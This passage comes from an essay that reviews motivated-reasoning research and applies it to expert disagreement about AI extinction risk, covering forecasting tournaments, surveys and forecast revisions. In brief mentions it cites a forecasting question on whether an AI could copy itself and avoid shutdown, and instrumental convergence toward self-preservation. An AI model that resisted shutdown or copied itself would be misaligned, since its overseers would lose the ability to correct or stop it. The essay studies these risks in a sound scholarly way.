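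For the third experiment, Velez and Liu replaced the short arguments with a passionate but civil paragraph rebutting the participants' positions. Compared with an unrelated text, it lowered participants' agreement with their own positions by 0.51 points on a seven-point scale. Many participants had started at the top of that scale and could not move higher, so the figure may exaggerate the moderation. Velez and Liu therefore developed two measures with more room at the top. Attitude defense measured how willing people were to defend their position in settings such as a public interview, and extremity measured what sacrifices they would make for it.

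They used these in a fourth experiment, with 2,017 people, and made the rebuttals hostile. One participant who favored free public college read that it was time to "stop expecting handouts". This time people became more entrenched, with attitude defense rising by 0.19 points and extremity by 0.18. In a fifth experiment, with 1,922 people, a hostile rebuttal again raised extremity, by 0.20 points, but did not change attitude defense. A civil rebuttal lowered attitude defense by 0.22 points and had no clear effect on extremity.

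These last two experiments only partly support Taber and Lodge, who had predicted that a balanced set of arguments would polarize people. The experiments used one-sided attacks, and Velez and Liu suggest that people may simply respond to hostility with hostility. Still, the 2006 materials included impassioned arguments from real interest groups, and their tone may explain some of the difference from the results of later studies, which used calmer arguments.

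The lack of polarization also doesn't show that people reason without directional motives. Several political scientists made this point about Coppock's book in a discussion he published in *Conversation Among Critics* (Coppock, Mutz and colleagues, 2023). Andrew Little argued that motivated reasoning often weakens the effect of information but seldom reverses it, and that it may explain why people fail to converge. Druckman noted that Coppock had neither measured nor manipulated anyone's motives. John Sides objected that Coppock had set aside group cues, which usually accompany political messages and signal which party or group supports what. Polls show the American parties moving apart on many issues, which could happen even if everyone updated in parallel, provided that each side mostly encountered different information.

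### Does knowledge make the bias worse?

Most later tests of the sophistication effect have measured skill with numbers or a habit of careful thinking, where Taber and Lodge had measured political knowledge. The most influential is Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*. They gave participants a table of results from an invented trial of a skin cream and asked whether the cream helped:

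| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

Kahan and colleagues showed some participants a table of results for a skin cream. The cream looks effective because the largest number in the table, 223, counts the users whose rash improved. But the rash improved in only 75 percent of the people who used the cream, against 84 percent of those who did not. Most people misread the result, though people who are good with numbers get it right more often. Other participants saw the same numbers labeled as the results of a ban on carrying guns. Numerate liberals and conservatives tended to find the right answer only when it suited their politics, so the political divide was widest among the people best able to read the table. Kahan and colleagues concluded that people use their reasoning skill to protect beliefs that mark them as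 members of a group. Yudkowsky had feared something similar about skilled skeptics.

Some attempts to repeat the result have succeeded and others have failed. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2020), in *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*, listed four successes, including one by Kahan and Peters themselves with 1,596 people and one on climate change with 504 Australians. They dismissed a failed attempt with 55 participants as far too small.

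Connor and colleagues' own study asked 746 people, most of them British, about a strict immigration policy. Participants' politics biased their answers, but the bias was no greater among more numerate participants. The researchers say in their summary that they reproduced the motivated numeracy effect. This is misleading, because the original finding was surprising for the extra polarization among numerate people. The test was also weak, because they recruited fewer than half of the 1,600 participants they had planned for, and because everyone spent ten minutes researching the topic before seeing the table, which may have changed how they reasoned.

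Two Swedish-led studies added to the doubts. Persson, Andersson and colleagues (2021), in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy*, committed to their analysis in advance and did not cleanly reproduce the effect. Maguire, Persson and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, used the same kind of task for questions about masks, vaccines and lockdowns. Among 1,114 Democrats and Republicans, they found no political bias, and therefore none that increased with numeracy.

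Kahan and Peters had replied to early failures to replicate the effect by saying that it would show up only in a large sample of ordinary Americans. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) tested this claim in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*. They recruited 2,355 people from a panel that represents the US population, after checking with one of the original researchers that the panel was suitable. The questions covered gun control and four other divisive topics. Participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer suited their politics. Numerate people did better than others, but their advantage was virtually the same whether or not the correct answer suited their politics.

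On gun control, the original topic, the results leaned in the opposite direction. A congenial answer improved accuracy by 19 points among the less numerate half and by only 2 among the more numerate, although the difference between the halves was not statistically significant. This study deserves more weight than the earlier ones because it was about twice the size of the original and met the conditions that the original's defenders had set. Among the previous replications, Stagnaro and colleagues counted one independent success, six failures and three mixed results, including that of Persson's team. They left out two studies that Connor and colleagues had counted as successes, so the record is somewhat less one-sided than their tally.

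*Bayesian or biased?* measured changes in belief directly. In its first study, 501 Americans judged how likely it was that each of 16 political statements was true. After each judgment they saw the word TRUE or FALSE, knowing that it was right two times in three, and they later judged the statements again. Bayes' rule gives the correct revision. For example, someone who was 80 percent sure of a statement and then saw FALSE should drop to 67 percent, because the signal halves the odds from 4:1 to 2:1. People who scored higher on a test of analytic thinking came closer to the correct revisions, and Tappin and colleagues found little sign that they favored their own party more than lower scorers did.

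That is good evidence that analytic people don't simply refuse unwelcome information. But a one-word signal has no premises to dispute, so knowledgeable people in this study couldn't use the additional counterarguments they knew.

The same three researchers used a table-reading task again in *Rethinking the Link Between Cognitive Sophistication and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2021). People's politics usually go together with their factual beliefs, so evidence against their party's position also tends to contradict what they already think is true. In three studies, the researchers statistically separated the effects of political identity and prior factual beliefs. Political identity biased people's reasoning, but no more among sophisticated people than among others. Sophistication did fairly consistently magnify the influence of prior factual beliefs.

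This is still consistent with part of the sophistication effect, since Taber and Lodge's prediction was about people's existing views on an issue, not their party. It could also help explain why, in American surveys, the best-educated and most scientifically literate partisans often disagree most about questions such as climate change. But Stagnaro and colleagues looked for the same interaction with prior beliefs in their larger sample and did not find it.

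Velez and Liu's third experiment comes closer to the original question because it combined political knowledge, written arguments and a measure of opinion. The civil rebuttal moderated the opinions of the most knowledgeable third of participants by 0.433 points more on the seven-point scale than those of the least knowledgeable third. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048) and came from an exploratory analysis, so it doesn't establish that knowledge makes people more open to persuasion. But it goes against the prediction that knowledgeable people resist unwelcome arguments most.

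## Whether the findings describe expert disagreement about AI risk

AI experts disagree widely about how dangerous AI is. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI at 99 percent, with his fellow computer scientist Yann LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero.

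If Taber and Lodge's effects explain expert disagreement about AI risk, that disagreement should show three patterns. Under the prior attitude effect, worried and unworried experts would each rate the other camp's arguments as weaker, even when the arguments were equally good. Under attitude polarization, an expert who put the risk at 30 percent and another who put it at 2 percent might read the same balanced set of arguments and end at 40 and 1. Under the sophistication effect, opinions would be most spread out among the experts who knew the arguments best, because well-informed experts in each camp would hold more extreme views than the rest of their camp.

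No study appears to have tested whether the findings hold for AI experts by giving them equal numbers of arguments for and against AI risk, as Taber and Lodge did with gun control. A few studies have tested parts of the question.

Field's survey of 111 AI researchers, engineers and graduate students included a small reading experiment. Respondents rated their agreement with statements such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", read one of four short, randomly assigned texts, and rated the statements again. Three texts warned about the dangers of technology, and the fourth was a magazine article on AI that did not mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly, but by too little to rule out chance. Field suggests that people may have been defensive. But the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect, because only 87 respondents, about 22 per text, got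 past the reading, and it took them less than five minutes. None of the texts argued that the risk is small.

In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed an audience before and after it heard both sides. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wrote a book with Yudkowsky on the danger of AI, gave a short talk at Harvard. Greg Kestin, a physicist, then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the average estimate of the chance that AI will cause extinction or something similarly bad rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and the rest did not change them.

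Starting estimates did not significantly predict who changed their estimates, whereas polarization would have pushed low estimates lower and high estimates higher. But Soares was both the speaker and an author of the study, there was no comparison group, and the audience was unusually worried to begin with. The median answer from AI researchers to a similar question in 2023 was 5 percent. Of the ten people in the audience who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. They may have resisted the arguments or heard them before.

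In *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, Grace (2024) described four rounds of an informal poll that showed ordinary Americans arguments for AI risk. A commenter on the AI Impacts blog noted that adding counterarguments reversed the average effect. That is a reason to test arguments from both sides together, but an average cannot show whether people who started on opposite sides moved further apart in their views.

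### Forecasters who argued for weeks

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, gives better evidence on whether discussion drives people's views further apart. Experts worked with "superforecasters", people with outstanding records at predicting world events, and had incentives to share persuasive arguments. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) that neither group persuaded the other much about AI. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent.

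Experts expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and superforecasters in 2035. AI systems reached that standard in 2025, so the experts were closer. According to the You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a follow-up in September 2025 found that both groups had badly underestimated recent progress, and that superforecasters had given only a 9.7 percent chance to benchmark results that had since occurred. If worry had led the experts to exaggerate, they would probably have forecast faster progress than occurred. Still, the follow-up doesn't show which group is right about extinction, because rapid progress is only one part of the case for extinction risk.

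Some readers of the tournament's results suspected that the superforecasters had never properly absorbed the case for AI risk. The institute therefore ran an adversarial collaboration, a study in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It recruited eleven skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had given AI less than a 1 percent chance of causing extinction. The eleven "concerned" participants were safety researchers and other researchers who knew about AI. The institute found many of these participants through staff at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk and also paid for the study.

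For eight weeks in April and May 2023 the participants read, argued on a forum and held video calls in which they had to summarize each other's views. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. At the start and the end they estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years:

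| | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |

The disagreement persisted but shrank slightly. The gap between the medians fell from 24.9 percentage points to 19.9. A line through the two medians, drawn as in Taber and Lodge's test, has a slope of 0.80, and polarization requires a slope above 1. Relative odds, which are useful here because small changes matter more near zero, also converged. The concerned group's odds of catastrophe were 333 times the skeptics' at the start and 208 times at the end.

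This convergence can't be credited to the discussion, because there was no comparison group. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs, but three of the six gave policy responses to AI as their reason, including one who went from 60 percent to 30. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments and the public were starting to take the risk more seriously. Five skeptics raised their forecasts and four lowered them, and the skeptics' mean fell along with the concerned group's. Both groups may have been responding in the same direction to the same news, as in parallel updating.

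Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that the camps disagreed because they misunderstood each other, since each could list the other's best arguments much as the other side would have put them. They also found that events before 2030 would do little to resolve the disagreement. One of the most useful questions was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer would on average narrow the gap between them from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

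The camps were much closer on the distant future. Both thought it about 90 percent likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. The skeptics gave a 30 percent chance to a set of very bad outcomes from AI within the next thousand years, including extinction and a halving of the population, and the concerned group gave 40 percent. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450.

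Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to different starting assumptions. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned participants started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. People with such different assumptions can weigh the same evidence fairly and still disagree widely, as Coppock's Bayesian account of biased ratings would predict.

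Each camp could still apply its standards in a biased way. Skeptics argued that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to go extinct, while one concerned participant argued that survival required many things to go right. An experimenter could look for the prior attitude effect by having both camps rate many-step arguments for each conclusion.

Rosenberg and colleagues also allow that motives may have played a part, citing Kunda's work when they ask why so much discussion changed so little. They found that participants expected to learn a great deal from whether their own peers changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think the more likely reason is that people would take such a change as a sign of surprising new information, though it could also reflect a wish to fit in.

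### Knowledge and concern

Field found that the respondents who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned. Sixty-three percent had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as self-preservation. People who knew the term better were less likely to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounted for only about 5 percent of the variation in answers. Of those who knew about scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15 percent agreed that people can always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41 percent of the rest.

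Field infers that some skepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research. Whether or not that is right, the finding differs from a sophistication effect, which would make knowledgeable people on both sides more extreme. If knowledge moved everyone toward concern, informed skeptics would be less skeptical than uninformed ones, and opinions might converge.

The link may also be weak evidence about knowledge in general. The safety terms on the questionnaire come from a literature written largely by people who take the risk seriously, and the more concerned respondents scored slightly lower on technical terms from ordinary machine learning. Only about one in ten of the people Field emailed replied, and most of the safety researchers who did came from the fellowship program that funded the survey. Because these researchers knew the terms and worried about the risk, even a small number of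 them could produce much of the correlation.

*But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* (Noosphere89, 2025) quotes the economist Philip Trammell on a further problem. People who are unconvinced by the first round of arguments for an unusual claim leave, those who stay hear a second round, and so on. Before long, nearly everyone who knows the deeper arguments believes the claim, because the people who would have rejected them have already left.

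Suppose the case has five steps and each step convinces four out of five of the people who hear it. Of 1,000 people, 328 will accept the whole case and 672 will reject it at some step. Whichever step a skeptic rejected, 80 percent of the people who heard it found it convincing. Believers can therefore correctly say that most people who study each argument agree with it, and that each skeptic's objection looks wrong to most people who know the reply. This can happen without anyone being biased, whether the claim is true or false.

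Under the post, the LessWrong member Raemon replied that reading the critics, including Hanson, had helped persuade him over about four years. He wrote that "they engaged with the arguments badly". That is a legitimate reason to trust the critics less, if he judged them fairly. But the prior attitude effect would produce the same impression, so his impression alone can't show whether he did.

Critics may also have reasons for not replying in detail. The skeptical essay *AI as Normal Technology* sets out a worldview and explains that a point-by-point response to the literature on superintelligence would have made the essay several times longer.

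Trammell's argument suggests a remedy: have people hear all the arguments, even if the early ones don't convince them. The adversarial collaboration came close to this by paying skeptics to keep going, and their views barely changed. But the institute had chosen them for their skepticism, so their reaction does not show how a random group would respond.

### Accusations of motivated reasoning

Each camp has accused the other of believing what suits it. In *Is AI Optimism Just Hope and Handwaving*, the newsletter writer Raj Jha lists motivated reasoning among the sources of optimism. He thinks most people are driven by status, which makes mocking "doomer talk" safer than joining in. Kestin and Soares suggest that AI researchers' choice of career may bias them toward low estimates of the danger. *AI Risks* (2023), an essay on the website of the security expert Bruce Schneier, describes some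 participants as "motivated by potential business revenue".

As evidence, Jha cites the early researchers on smoking and lung cancer, who were right even though people derided them as "health fascists". But people have also mocked many false alarms. Field's survey allows a rough check of the claim about careers. On a five-point scale, industry respondents agreed more than academics that catastrophic risks are overstated (3.57 to 3.27), which fits the claim. Yet they agreed less than academics that safety work wastes time (1.86 to 2.29). Only about 18 respondents were from industry, so neither difference means much.

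Safety researchers scored 1.57 on whether the risks are overstated, far from both groups. Their careers depend on the risk being serious, so an argument that career interests shape people's views of the risk applies to them at least as well. More probably, many of them chose the work because they were already worried.

The accusations against the worried camp concern identity and community. In *Against Doom and Pause AI*, a blogger complains that "team doom has, seemingly, not changed any of its opinions" while AI has changed. One skeptic in the adversarial collaboration, under the alias Blake, objected that the concerned side "spends too much time in silos that lack ideological diversity". The institute's recruitment lends this some support, since the concerned group came largely through one foundation and the effective altruism community around it. But the group's members disagreed widely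 at the start, with estimates ranging from 4 to 65 percent.

None of these critics has evidence like Kunda's caffeine experiment, which compared people with similar beliefs but different things to lose. A comparable study might follow researchers who held the same views about AI, some of whom later acquired shares in an AI company. Without such evidence, the accusations are guesses, and Yudkowsky's advice to look first for factual mistakes applies to both sides.

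Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions of AI progress with 18 months of results. Leaders of AI companies, who have an obvious interest in exciting forecasts, had been only a little too optimistic, while superforecasters, who have no such interest, had underestimated progress most. Anyone who dismissed the company leaders because of their motives would have made a worse forecast. The leaders' accuracy about progress doesn't make them reliable on safety, where their interests favor reassurance.

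### Experts who changed their forecasts

At least some people who worry about AI risk do change their minds, despite the complaint that they never do. The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, checked its measurable predictions and found that progress was at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to 75. At the start of 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish member of the team, expected the automation of coding in late 2029, well after the scenario's date. By April he had moved his estimate to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

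The largest revision came on 10 November 2026, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. In August, Kokotajlo had given only even odds that it would arrive before 2029.

Their main reason was a METR report on Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) that METR had spent eleven weeks studying internal data and interviewing staff. METR estimated that the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, or 1.1 to 2.9 times as fast under other assumptions about how hard the test questions were. It guessed that AI itself now caused about 80 percent of the speed-up. It also judged that growth in computing power for training did not explain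 the change, but left the evidence for this out of the public version of the report.

Revising away from a view one is known for is better evidence of fair judgment than revising toward it, because motivated reasoners would be more willing to revise toward it. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own scenario, found that progress had been slower than they had written, and published the result even though it hurt their case. Three concerned participants in the adversarial collaboration also lowered their estimates of the risk of catastrophe when governments did more than they had expected.

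The November revision is harder to classify. It went against the team's August forecasts, and even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4 percent chance to so large a speed-up. Evidence that surprising should change a forecast a great deal. But the revision also took the team back to the year in their famous scenario, and they put "After All" in the title. Someone who wanted to be proved right would have welcomed the METR report despite its missing evidence. Kokotajlo wrote that he felt fear, sadness and anger. He may have both wanted to be right and dreaded it, so it isn't clear which conclusion a motive would have favored.

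Others revised their forecasts in the same direction. Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reported that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027. Todd admitted that he had underestimated progress, but this was consistent with the view he was known for, since he had argued in 2025 that human-level AI might well arrive by 2030. These forecasts also concern when AI will become powerful, and a person can move that date three years earlier without changing their estimate of how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe.

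The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who takes the danger very seriously, thought the AI Futures Project had gone slightly too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he put the chance of AI replacing human researchers in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. He also thought that many people had failed to respond to earlier reports from Anthropic and OpenAI and were only then correcting this. One would expect such delays if motivated reasoning weakens the effect of unwelcome evidence without reversing it. But outsiders also had a good reason to wait for METR, since the earlier reports came from companies describing their own progress.
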